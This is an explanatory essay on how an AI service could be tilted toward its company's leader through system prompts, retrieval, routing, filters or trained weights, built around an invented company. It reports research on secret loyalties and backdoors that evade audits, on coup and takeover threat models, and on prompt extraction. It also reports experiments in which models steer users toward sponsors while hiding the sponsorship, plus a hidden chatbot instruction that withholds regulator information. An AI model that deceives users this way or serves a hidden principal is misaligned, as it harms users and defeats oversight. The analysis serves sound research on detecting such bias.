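# Making an AI system serve its company's leader: changes to prompts, routing and filters compared with changes to the weights

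## Where in an AI service can a bias toward its leader be put in?

An AI assistant that people reach through a website or an app has two parts. One is a model, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. The other is the software around the model, which adds instructions to the user's message, fetches documents, chooses which model will answer, screens inputs and outputs, and keeps records. The company controls both parts, and so does its leader, to a degree that varies between companies. A leader who wanted the assistant to favour him could have staff change the software or train the preference into the model. Both methods could produce the same answer for a user, but they differ in who inside the company would see the change, how long it would keep working, and what an investigator could find afterwards.

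Larkfield, an invented company, sells a general-purpose assistant that its own directors use. After a poor year, one director gives the assistant the accounts and asks whether the board should keep the chief executive. The assistant recommends keeping him, saying that replacing him would do more harm than good. The answer shows no sign of bias and may be sound advice, but the director would read the same words if the answer had been influenced by a hidden instruction, a search that returned only articles favorable to the chief executive, or the assistant's training.

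### From the message to the answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes an AI model, such as GPT-5, from an AI system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

A model is a network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. Training sets the weights in two stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network huge amounts of text, images and audio for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine it by training it further on chosen examples or by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising those they don't. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of pre-training data greatly affects both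 what a system can do and what it tends to do. Developers save the finished weights as a checkpoint, which the service runs for its users and which conversations do not change. Everything the company puts around the checkpoint is the deployment layer.

The director's question passes through that layer first. The software assembles a prompt by putting the company's own instructions, called the system prompt, before her message and adding the earlier conversation and the accounts she supplied. She normally cannot see the system prompt. The model receives all of this as one text. If the question calls for recent facts, a retrieval step adds web pages or documents, and what the model writes about the chief executive may then depend on which articles the search ranked highest.

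A router may then decide which model handles the request. BrainAI Pro's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a second-hand summary of OpenAI's documentation, describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools it needs and the user's explicit requests. That router also learns continuously from user signals, so its choices can change without an engineer editing a rule.

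Classifiers, which are smaller models that judge text, may check a request before the main model receives it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold Claude Fable 5 as the safeguarded public version of Claude Mythos 5. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, classifiers screened every prompt to Fable 5, and the service either refused test prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, which is called a fallback. Professional testers could not readily tell which of the two models had answered. Anthropic's developer guide does describe labels for programmers. A block by a classifier and a refusal by the model both arrive as a "refusal", but another field identifies the classifier, and the service marks automatic fallbacks. A single rule can apply to many products. According to Anthropic's help page on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, automatic switching works the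 same way in several places, including the web, mobile and desktop apps and the coding tool.

The main model then computes an answer from the prompt and its weights. An output check may block or replace that answer before the director sees it. These layers can produce identical results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers and offline detection as parts of one safety stack, so a refusal can come from the weights or from the software around them. Praise for a chief executive can also come from either.

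Finally, the service logs the exchange, which is too late to change the answer but affects whether anyone can reconstruct it. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic required 30 days' retention of Fable 5 requests for safety monitoring. A profile of OpenAI's flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives 30 days for OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, with no retention for eligible customers approved by OpenAI. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra also describes monitoring the model for misaligned behaviour wherever outside users have it operate tools.

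Companies arrange these steps in different orders, and many of the settings can vary from user to user. A feature flag, for instance, switches a behaviour on for chosen accounts without a new software release. For Larkfield, the points of influence are these:

| Point in the service | What the company controls | What a tilt toward the chief executive would look like | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
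| Pre-training | The material the model learns from | A favourable general impression of him | Yes |
| Post-training | The examples and the rewards | A learned habit of taking his side | Yes |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | An instruction on how to discuss the leadership | No |
| Retrieval | Sources and their ranking | Friendly coverage crowds out the rest | No |
| Router and fallback | Which model answers | A different model handles questions about him | No, but a different checkpoint may answer |
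| Input and output checks | What to block or replace | Criticism of him meets a refusal | No |
| Logging | What to keep, and for how long | None; only the evidence changes | No |

### What counts as a secret loyalty

A bias at one of these points is not necessarily a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses that term for a model whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The summary in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also requires that somebody deliberately caused the model to serve the principal. The definition refers to a model, but a concealed instruction in Larkfield's system prompt could serve the same principal, with the same intent, while the weights stayed neutral. A comparison of the two routes therefore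 has to apply the term to the whole system.

A loyalty is secret only if the company does not disclose it. If Larkfield published a rule that its assistant defends the company's management, customers could leave, and directors would know to discount the advice. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a company writes into its model spec, the document that describes how its model should behave. They call for technical defences against secret loyalties because these are designed to evade such scrutiny.

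A model that obeys whoever is using it does not consistently serve any one person. It will write a speech defending the chief executive if he asks for one, and the case for dismissing him if the director asks. The director was the user at Larkfield, so obedience to the user cannot explain an answer biased toward someone else.

Intent is harder to settle, because models can favour their makers when nobody appears to have arranged it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries on eight models. In the basic task, the model had to write one of two names after each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. On the public website, OpenAI's GPT-4o paired words in its own favour over Google's Gemini 98 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Through the programming interface, the figure was 53 per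 cent, which was not statistically significant. The team suspected that the interface lacked the line in the website's system prompt that identifies the model. When they added such a line, the figure rose to 94 per cent. When the line identified GPT-4o as Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2 per cent.

The preference extended to chief executives, though less evenly. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o favoured OpenAI's Sam Altman over Anthropic's Dario Amodei in 80 per cent of pairings; when given the rival's identity, it still did so in 67 per cent. It preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to Altman under both identities, which Lehr and colleagues link to how well known the men are. Pairing words is very different from advising a board, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. But the team found the same tendency in simulated business decisions, such as rating a job candidate, where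 responses favoured the option aligned with the model's assigned identity about 66 per cent of the time. An instruction to be neutral barely reduced it. Larkfield's assistant might therefore favour its chief executive without anyone having deliberately made it do so, and the bias alone could not establish intent.

In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Kwon and colleagues cite this behaviour as a reason to take the threat of bias toward a company's leader seriously. xAI called the behaviour unintended.

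Kwon and colleagues propose that deliberate loyalties vary in breadth of activation and breadth of action. Breadth of activation is the range of situations in which the loyalty operates, from one narrow trigger to a continuous assessment of every context. Breadth of action is the range of things the system then does, from one pre-specified act to whatever it judges useful. An assistant with a loyalty narrow in both respects would act on it only when someone asked about the chief executive's job, and would always recommend keeping him. Researchers call a fixed link of that sort a backdoor, and Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports narrow loyalties trained into research models. An assistant with a loyalty broad in both respects would try to advance his interests generally. It might soften a summary of a lawsuit in one conversation and talk down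 a rival candidate in another.

A broad loyalty demands far more of a model than a backdoor does. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, someone who plants a backdoor specifies a behaviour, while someone who plants a broad loyalty specifies a goal. The model must then represent who the principal is and what he wants, recognise an opportunity, weigh the risk of discovery and choose how to act. The same essay points out that investigators have an advantage with loyalties, because the list of people and bodies for whom someone might plausibly build one is finite, while a backdoor's trigger could be almost anything. A tester can therefore at least ask whether an assistant favours its developer's chief executive, even if answering takes many trials.

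The two dimensions also apply to the deployment layer, although researchers developed them for trained models. A filter that reacts to the chief executive's name is narrow on both, while a standing instruction to look after his interests is broad on both, to the extent that the model follows it.

### Why the leader is a plausible principal

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out the concern about company leaders in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They examine how one person or a small group could seize a state using AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They name three risk factors: AI systems that replace human staff could be openly loyal to one institutional leader, AI systems could have secret loyalties, and a few people could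 gain exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

One analysis of secret loyalties covers government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries, but rates an executive at a leading AI project as the person such a system would most likely serve. Executives already hold power over their companies. An executive can demand unrestricted access to internal models on grounds of productivity or legal risk, and employees would find it hard to refuse. As AI takes over AI research, the colleagues who might have objected are no longer involved. The executive could then direct an obedient AI workforce to build the next generation of systems with a hidden loyalty to him. Each generation could pass that loyalty to the next, until such systems were in use in the government or the army.

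*AI Integrity* (2026) instead lists nation states, insiders, misaligned AI systems and terrorists as threat actors. It describes the insider as someone who might be motivated by ideology, foreign recruitment or grievance, and who has direct access to training infrastructure but is limited to one person's access and expertise. That description fits a disloyal engineer. A chief executive may lack the engineer's skills, but he can give orders to people who have them, and he may be able to discourage any later inquiry.

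Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar offer scenarios and arguments about future systems, and they cite no recorded case of an executive adding such a bias. In April 2025 they wrote that it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing, because the training takes a lot of technical work and models at the time were capable only of basic deception that was easy to discover. This argument applies to changes to the weights but less well to the deployment layer, where a change may consist of a few sentences of text and involve no training. How many people would notice such a change depends on how the company controls its prompts and settings.

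Their countermeasures also focus on how the model is made. They would divide development among separate teams, have several people review all code, log and review internal use of AI, and design security to withstand even the most senior insiders. They also propose a digital fingerprint, a short code that developers compute from the weights immediately after training and store in several safe places. If anyone later changed the weights, recomputing the fingerprint would give a different code. At Larkfield, this would expose a bias added to the weights after training, but not one introduced during training or written into the system prompt.

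### Two kinds of durability

A behaviour is durable if it keeps shaping answers through software updates, new model versions and staff changes, with no further effort from the person who introduced it. Evidence can also be durable, meaning that enough records survive for an investigator to establish what changed, when, and on whose order.

A bias and the evidence of it can last for different lengths of time. Suppose Larkfield's system prompt included an instruction favouring its leader only during the week of the board meeting. The behaviour would last a week, but the record of the edit might last for years or disappear with a 30-day log, depending on what the company keeps. A preference in the weights would persist for as long as the service ran that checkpoint, or models derived from it that still carried the preference. If the company kept the checkpoint, it would also remain available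 for examination, though there might be no document showing who had asked for the training.

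## What can a hidden instruction in the system prompt make a model do?

A sentence about the chief executive in Larkfield's system prompt could change the advice the director receives. The size of the change would depend on what the model learned in training about whose instructions to follow and which to refuse.

### Why the model follows the company

Markers separate the system prompt from the director's message in the text the model receives, but nothing in the network's design makes the system prompt binding. The model learns to treat it as binding in post-training, when developers show it conversations with conflicting instructions and reward answers that follow the party with more authority. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) credits a team led by Eric Wallace with proposing an explicit hierarchy in which the user's instructions rank below the system prompt.

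AI companies publish the order of priority they want their models to give instructions. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's Model Spec of May 2024, which puts messages from OpenAI first, then those from developers who build products on the model, then those from users. Later versions add root rules that no system message may override. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes a similar order of trust, from Anthropic to operators (the businesses that build on its model) to users.

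Training a model to put the system prompt above user messages has legitimate uses. For example, a bank needs its customer assistant to stick to banking whatever a customer types. But this priority depends on where an instruction appears, whatever its purpose, so the same training also makes the model inclined to follow a system prompt instruction that works against the user.

In Larkfield's own app, the company writes every instruction above the director's message. Another firm that built a product on Larkfield's model would add its own system prompt below Larkfield's. Neumann and colleagues point out that each party in such a chain sees only the text it wrote. If the firm's product began to flatter Larkfield's chief executive, the firm could not tell whether the cause was its own prompt, Larkfield's, or some interaction of the two.

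The order is also only a learned tendency. Neumann and colleagues cite earlier research in which models struggled to follow complex constraints, particularly in long conversations.

### A quick edit with a narrow reach

Changing a prompt is much faster than changing a model. *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, an in.gr article relaying a Washington Post report on extracted prompts, describes system instructions as an easy way to adjust a chatbot without another slow and expensive round of training. When Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI removed a line encouraging it to speak bluntly and not to fear offending the politically correct. OpenAI's coding tool Codex is instructed not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are plainly relevant. OpenAI apparently added this instruction after users noticed that ChatGPT had developed a fixation on goblins.

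A company can also use the system prompt to counter a model's bias toward its leader. After complaints that Grok often based its answers on Musk's posts, xAI added a rule to its system prompt. Under the rule, if a user asks for Grok's personal opinion on a politically controversial question that doesn't require a search, Grok should not look for or rely on the views of Musk or xAI.

An edit of this kind is also easy to undo. The weights have not changed, so once someone deletes the line, new conversations begin as they did before. The edit affects only products whose prompts contain it. The preference for itself that Lehr and colleagues measured in GPT-4o almost vanished outside the public website, apparently for this reason. At Larkfield, a sentence in the web app's prompt would not affect outside developers who call the model directly, and it would affect the mobile app or the coding tool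 only if they shared the same text. Someone who wanted the bias everywhere would have to add it to each product's prompt and keep it there each time a team rewrote that prompt.

### How much a mild suggestion changes the answer

Research on advertising has measured what happens when a system prompt favours someone other than the user. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Washington tested 23 models from seven families as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt stated that the company earned a commission from certain airlines and encouraged the model to favour them, without requiring it to. When a user asked for a flight, the model chose between a cheaper one and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The team ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning mode and type of user, and picked the sponsoring airlines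 at random each time so that a model's existing preference for certain airlines would not distort the result.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and the team checked whether the model mentioned a sponsored alternative and, if so, whether it disclosed the sponsorship. In a third, a user in financial trouble asked for advice while the prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost.

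| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship when raising a sponsored flight | Promoted a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers in any of the models' responses about flights. The influence came through which flight a model mentioned, how warmly it described it and what it left out. When Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsored flight, it described it more favourably than the one the user had asked for about 95 per cent of the time. A director at Larkfield who checked every fact in the assistant's advice might therefore find nothing wrong, because the bias could lie entirely in which facts the assistant had chosen.

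The team also tried to separate a general lean toward sponsors from a calculation about money. They varied the commission between 1 and 20 per cent and the user's wealth between $400 and $200,000, then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how each affected the odds of recommending the sponsored flight. The regression expresses the log-odds as a baseline for each model, minus a weight times the extra cost as a share of the user's wealth, plus a weight times the commission. Almost all the models had a moderate to high baseline. Most responded to the user's wealth, but their response to the size of the commission was inconsistent. For most models, the prompt's general encouragement seems to have mattered more than the amount the company stood to earn.

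Users who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation more often than users who seemed poor (64 per cent of the time against 49 per cent, averaged across models). An employee who tests Larkfield's assistant from an ordinary account may therefore see a weaker bias than a director does, even if both accounts use the same prompt.

Stronger instructions had less predictable effects. When the prompt told models to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally, many moved in the expected direction. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight far more often in nearly every case, frequently above 90 per cent, even when told to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus with extended reasoning switched off recommended it less under every instruction, including the one to serve the company. Someone who wrote a loyalty instruction would have to test it to be sure of its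 effect, and each test would create more records and possibly more witnesses.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten models with openly available weights and on two of the original OpenAI models. The open models chose the sponsored flight 47 per cent of the time, with a range from 17 to 81 per cent. GPT-4o chose it less often than the team expected from the original figures, and they suspect that OpenAI had changed the checkpoint behind that name between the two studies. If so, a prompt can lose some of its effect even when nobody edits it. Such measurements are also fragile. In the team's first attempt, the rate appeared to be only 4.7 per cent because the model judging the answers ran out of room before giving a verdict.

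While these experiments measured what models wrote, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people did after reading it. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 participants chose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Participants picked a sponsored book 61 per cent of the time with the chatbot and 22 per cent with search, and most did not notice any steering. A "Sponsored" label made no significant difference.

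Choosing a free book is a small decision, and a director who asks about the chief executive has more reason to be sceptical and more information of her own. But she would have fewer cues than someone looking at an advertisement. Ryan Liu, a co-author of the sponsor study, told the Indian Express that people can usually recognise an advertisement on Instagram by the borders of the post, while one in a chatbot's answer could be a single phrase or start mid-sentence.

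### Bias from a line that favours nobody

A system prompt can also change answers about people it does not mention. Neumann and colleagues told six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. Each model then wrote a 200-word description of each of the 50 groups, and a separate program scored how negative each description was.

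For each group described, the team measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions given to different audiences, then averaged the gaps. The average gap was larger when the audience was identified in the system prompt than when users introduced themselves in their own messages, except for GPT-4o mini, where the two averages were practically equal. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It wrote that centrists serve to preserve economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, and that centrists lack courage when the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist. When these users introduced themselves, both got nearly the same neutral account. In a second task, models ranked four candidates for resources such as an organ transplant. For five of the six models, the rankings moved further from the neutral baseline when the audience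 was identified in the system prompt.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position. The system prompt told the model who the user was and also asked it to answer in a way that stayed true to that identity, while the user's message said only "I am" followed by the description. Some of the difference may come from the extra request. The models date from 2024, and later training may have changed how they respond.

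The result still matters for anyone who checks prompts for bias. A reviewer at Larkfield who searched the system prompt for the chief executive's name would miss a line describing the user as a supporter of the current management, though that line could affect what the model wrote about his critics. Neumann and colleagues argue that audits should examine system prompts as well as training data and outputs.

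### Instructions that served the company

In October 2026 the American privacy firm Redact found hidden instructions that WhatsApp had written for its support chatbot. According to TecnoAndroid's *WhatsApp, il chatbot di supporto aveva 102 istruzioni nascoste*, Redact examined 545 help pages and found 102 blocks of text addressed to the chatbot on 80 of them. Visitors could not see the blocks on screen, but anyone could read them in the pages' source code. The instructions on the page about deleting an account barred the chatbot from recommending that users contact any data protection authority or regulator. If a user mentioned lawyers or a lawsuit, the chatbot was not to cite privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR, even when the user had raised them first.

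РБК-Украина's *Скандальный слив кода*, citing Wired, reports that journalists confirmed that archived copies from 9 October contained the text, and that it was gone from the live pages by 18 October. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, removed it after Wired asked about it. According to Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026), spokesman Joshua Breckman blamed a technical error for the exposure and said that WhatsApp wants its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice. He added that the company openly informs users about their data rights, but he did not say how long the text had been visible.

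His explanation fits some of the instructions better than others. A company has good reason to stop a support chatbot from interpreting its contracts. But naming the regulator that handles complaints is not legal advice, and WhatsApp's own European privacy notice tells users they may complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission. Redact itself said that most of the instructions had legitimate purposes, and some protected users, such as a ban on suggesting that minors lie about their age.

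As TecnoAndroid notes, the discovery revealed the rules but not the conversations, so nobody outside Meta knows how often the chatbot followed them. The instructions protected a company, and no report links them to an executive. They were in the help pages rather than one central prompt, apparently so that the chatbot would read them along with each article. They show that a large company wrote instructions to keep useful information from users, who could not tell this from the answers. The equivalent at Larkfield would be an assistant that discussed the chief executive's record accurately but never suggested that the board commission an independent review.

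### Where a hidden instruction fails

A hidden instruction may not stay hidden, because the model can repeat it. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, an Icelandic hobbyist, got the most popular chatbots to reveal their system prompts, which he then published. According to in.gr, the prompts run from 2,300 to 27,000 words, and most of their rules concern the chatbot's personality or company policy. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) used a capture-the-flag game, in which players try to obtain a hidden piece of text, and found leaks in about eight in ten models.

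Extracted system prompts are imperfect evidence. Neumann and colleagues note that some providers tell their models to keep the prompt confidential, for example in a prompt that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service suggests to its customers. They consider a model's own description of its prompt unreliable. A model may leave out a passage or invent one. An extracted prompt also shows only what one user account received in one product, and a reader can easily overlook one sentence in 27,000 words.

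A company's secrecy about its prompt is weak evidence of what the prompt contains. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views, lists eight common arguments against publishing prompts, including competition, security, legal liability and brand protection. Larkfield could truthfully cite any of them whether or not its prompt mentioned the chief executive.

Users can also weaken an instruction without knowing that it exists. When Maier and colleagues had the user first ask for a neutral comparison table, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 47 per cent to 1 per cent for the open models and from 53 per cent to zero for the two OpenAI models. A flight table shows the two prices side by side, which makes the more expensive option hard to defend. The director could ask Larkfield's assistant for a table of reasons to keep or replace the chief executive, but the table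 would have no measure as decisive as price, and the assistant would still choose which reasons to include.

Models can also refuse such instructions. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted payday lenders in at most 1 per cent of responses, while every other model that Wu and colleagues tested did so at least 60 per cent of the time. Maier and colleagues found such promotion in all 200 of their trials on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Yet Claude 4.5 Opus did not disclose the sponsorship in 98 per cent of the cases where it mentioned a sponsored flight. Following an instruction to favour a chief executive is more like concealing a commercial interest than promoting an obviously harmful product.

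Anthropic's constitution lets operators restrict what Claude does for users but forbids them to turn it against users, for example by having it deceive them in ways that damage their interests. Under the constitution, Claude may decline to show its system prompt but should not deny having one. It should also refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

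The tests do not show that models reliably follow such honesty rules. Claude 4.5 Opus was released about two months before the constitution, so its failure to mention sponsors does not directly test that text. In the e-book experiments, Salvi and colleagues told the models to conceal that they were promoting anything, and participants detected the steering less than 10 per cent of the time. Such a low rate would be very unlikely if the models had often refused or disclosed the promotion. None of these experiments asked a model to help someone gain or keep power, so they do not show how well models follow the rule on power.

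That rule might not apply at Larkfield anyway. A board may lawfully keep its chief executive, and an instruction to speak well of the management could pass for ordinary brand protection. The rule against deceiving users fits better, because the director believes she is getting independent advice. But Larkfield writes its own rules and trains its own model to follow them, so the model's resistance to such an instruction would depend on people who report to the chief executive.

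## What can routing, filters and retrieval change while the model stays the same?

A model can refuse or reveal an instruction only if it receives one. Larkfield could also influence the advice the director gets by changing which model answers her, which answers reach her, or which articles the model reads before it writes. None of these changes requires telling the model anything about the chief executive, so its honesty training would not lead it to object.

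### Choosing which model answers

A router uses the request and any other information the company supplies, such as the earlier conversation, the type of account or the load on the servers. It applies a fixed rule or a small trained model to pick one of the company's models and set options such as how long that model may reason. The director sees the chosen model's answer in the usual window.

In September 2025 ChatGPT users discovered that the model they had selected was not always the one that answered. OpenAI had earlier given them more control by adding manual modes for GPT-5 and bringing back the older GPT-4o, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported. According to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's self-published account, an investigation posted on X on 27 September found that some prompts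 went to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented. The investigation relied on telemetry, the technical data that software reports about its own operation. On OpenAI's forum, the post *Complaints about secretly switching models* described a screen that still displayed GPT-4o while GPT-5 answered.

These are users' claims, but OpenAI soon confirmed the switching itself. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Turley said that OpenAI had started testing a safety router, which could move a conversation on sensitive or emotional topics to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. The router worked message by message, and any switch was temporary. Turley also said ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

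Earlier that month, OpenAI had publicly described such a router for moments of "acute distress", and The Decoder noted that Turley's statement extended it to sensitive topics in general. Users objected that they could not tell when it was operating, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they had no way to turn it off. Asking the model is a weak check, because a user has to suspect a switch before asking. The reply may also depend on what the company has told the model about itself, as GPT-4o's preferences did in the experiments by Lehr and colleagues.

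Larkfield's router could send questions about the chief executive to a different model in the same way, but it can only choose among the models the company already has. If none of them favours him, rerouting would change how thorough or cautious the advice was, without reliably making it more favourable to him. A weaker model might miss a problem in the accounts that the main model would have caught, but it might equally miss a point in his defence. To get consistent support for him, Larkfield would need a second model trained to have that bias.

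Unusual routing does not prove intent. In 2025, a bug at Anthropic misrouted up to 16 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, according to the opinion column *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026).

### Blocking and redirecting

A filter classifies a piece of text, usually by scoring how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category. The company chooses the score that triggers the filter and what happens next, such as a refusal or a fallback.

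Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds such a classifier. Staff write rules for what to allow and what to block, use them to develop training data, then train and test the classifier. At launch, Anthropic set the biology classifier to block almost all biology questions, including many harmless ones, because it judged missing a danger to be far worse than raising a false alarm. It later rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent.

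A classifier that caught criticism of Larkfield's chief executive would need the same things, including a written account of what counts as criticism. A list of banned words would be quicker to make but much cruder. For example, a list that blocked his name would also block praise of him.

Filters can also react to text the user didn't write. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including web search results, files and stored memories of earlier conversations. At Larkfield, a director could ask a neutral question about the company's year and still trigger the filter because a search result mentioned a lawsuit against the chief executive.

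Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, so comparing them is an unusually direct way to measure what filters can change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, a document of safety tests and disclosures, reports results for both products and for Opus 4.8, the fallback model.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
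| SWE-bench Pro (repairs to real software) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |

On Terminal-Bench, 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal, and Opus 4.8 finished them. On the other two tests the scores were almost identical, which suggests the safeguards rarely interfered. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions involved no fallback. A filter on one subject can therefore leave a product's general performance almost unchanged. If Larkfield filtered only questions about its leadership, ordinary quality tests would not reveal the filter.

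Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) describes two configurations with identical weights, one for general use and one with looser safeguards for people and organisations the company has vetted. The same question can therefore get different treatment depending on who asks it. There are good reasons to give a vetted biologist more help than an anonymous user. But a company leader could also gain from such an arrangement if his own account were exempt from limits that applied to everyone else, even if no answer praised him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar list exclusive access of this kind among their risk factors.

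A filter cannot write an argument. If Larkfield's output filter blocked every recommendation to dismiss the chief executive, the director would receive a refusal, a stock message or another model's answer. She would read an argument for keeping him only if one of the models wrote it.

Over many conversations, though, a filter can shift the advice that people receive. Suppose the unfiltered assistant, asked the same question ten times, would recommend keeping the chief executive in six answers and dismissing him in four. If a filter blocked those four, people would receive only advice to keep him. Each delivered answer would be exactly what the model wrote, and a reviewer who read only those answers would have no way to know about the blocked ones.

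### Choosing what the model reads

Retrieval starts with a search query, which the model or the surrounding software writes from the user's question. The company's settings determine which sources the search covers, how it ranks them and how many passages it sends to the model. The model then writes its answer with those passages in its context and often cites them.

Suppose that Larkfield's search covers 40 articles about the company's poor year, that 20 of them criticise the chief executive, and that the model receives the top five. If the ranking ignored whether articles criticised him, two or three of the five would be critical on average. If it gave enough weight to the company's own announcements, all five could be favourable. The model might then summarise them faithfully and conclude that he had handled the year well. The director could check all five citations, find them genuine,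 and learn nothing about the critical articles that the search had left out.

A ranking rule that prefers official sources can have an innocent purpose, such as keeping rumours out of answers. It would favour the chief executive only because the company publishes the official account of its year. The rule wouldn't mention him, so a reviewer would have to run questions about him and compare the articles returned with those available to see its effect.

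Grok's searches for Musk's views and the hidden text in WhatsApp's help pages show that fetched material can bring a particular interest into an answer, although the Grok model itself appears to have chosen what to look up. Neither case included a measurement of how much the answers changed. The sponsorship experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that selection can matter a good deal, but they changed the system prompt, not a search ranking.

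Retrieval settings have no effect on an answer that uses no retrieved material. The model may have learned about the chief executive in pre-training, and what it learned may contradict the articles. In the Larkfield example the director supplied the accounts herself, so a biased search could change the context around the figures but not the figures themselves. She could also paste in a critical article, and the model would have to address it.

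### Claude Fable 5's unannounced limit

Routing, filtering and retrieval do not change how a model computes an answer from the text it receives. Anthropic went further when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, including a safeguard that made the model itself less useful for certain requests without telling the user.

The safeguard covered work on the most advanced language models, such as building pre-training systems or designing specialised chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the release, reproduces the original passage from the system card. Anthropic wrote that it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable protections. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would also restrain the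 customers most willing to break them.

In the same passage, Anthropic said that users would not be notified when this safeguard was applied, unlike its visible safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness through methods such as modifying the prompt, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, rather than hand a flagged request to a different model. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

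Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a paragraph of a 319-page document. In its launch post, the company listed the three visible safeguards and promised that users would always know when one of them was applied, but it left this one out.

Researchers began objecting within hours, and some criticized the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hampering everyone else, increasing the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, said that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress.

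Other critics accepted the aim but objected to the secrecy. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, said Anthropic had legitimate reasons for keeping others from using the model to build frontier systems, but called the concealment a serious mistake. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, asked in Interconnects why Anthropic had not simply used a visible classifier, as it had for biology.

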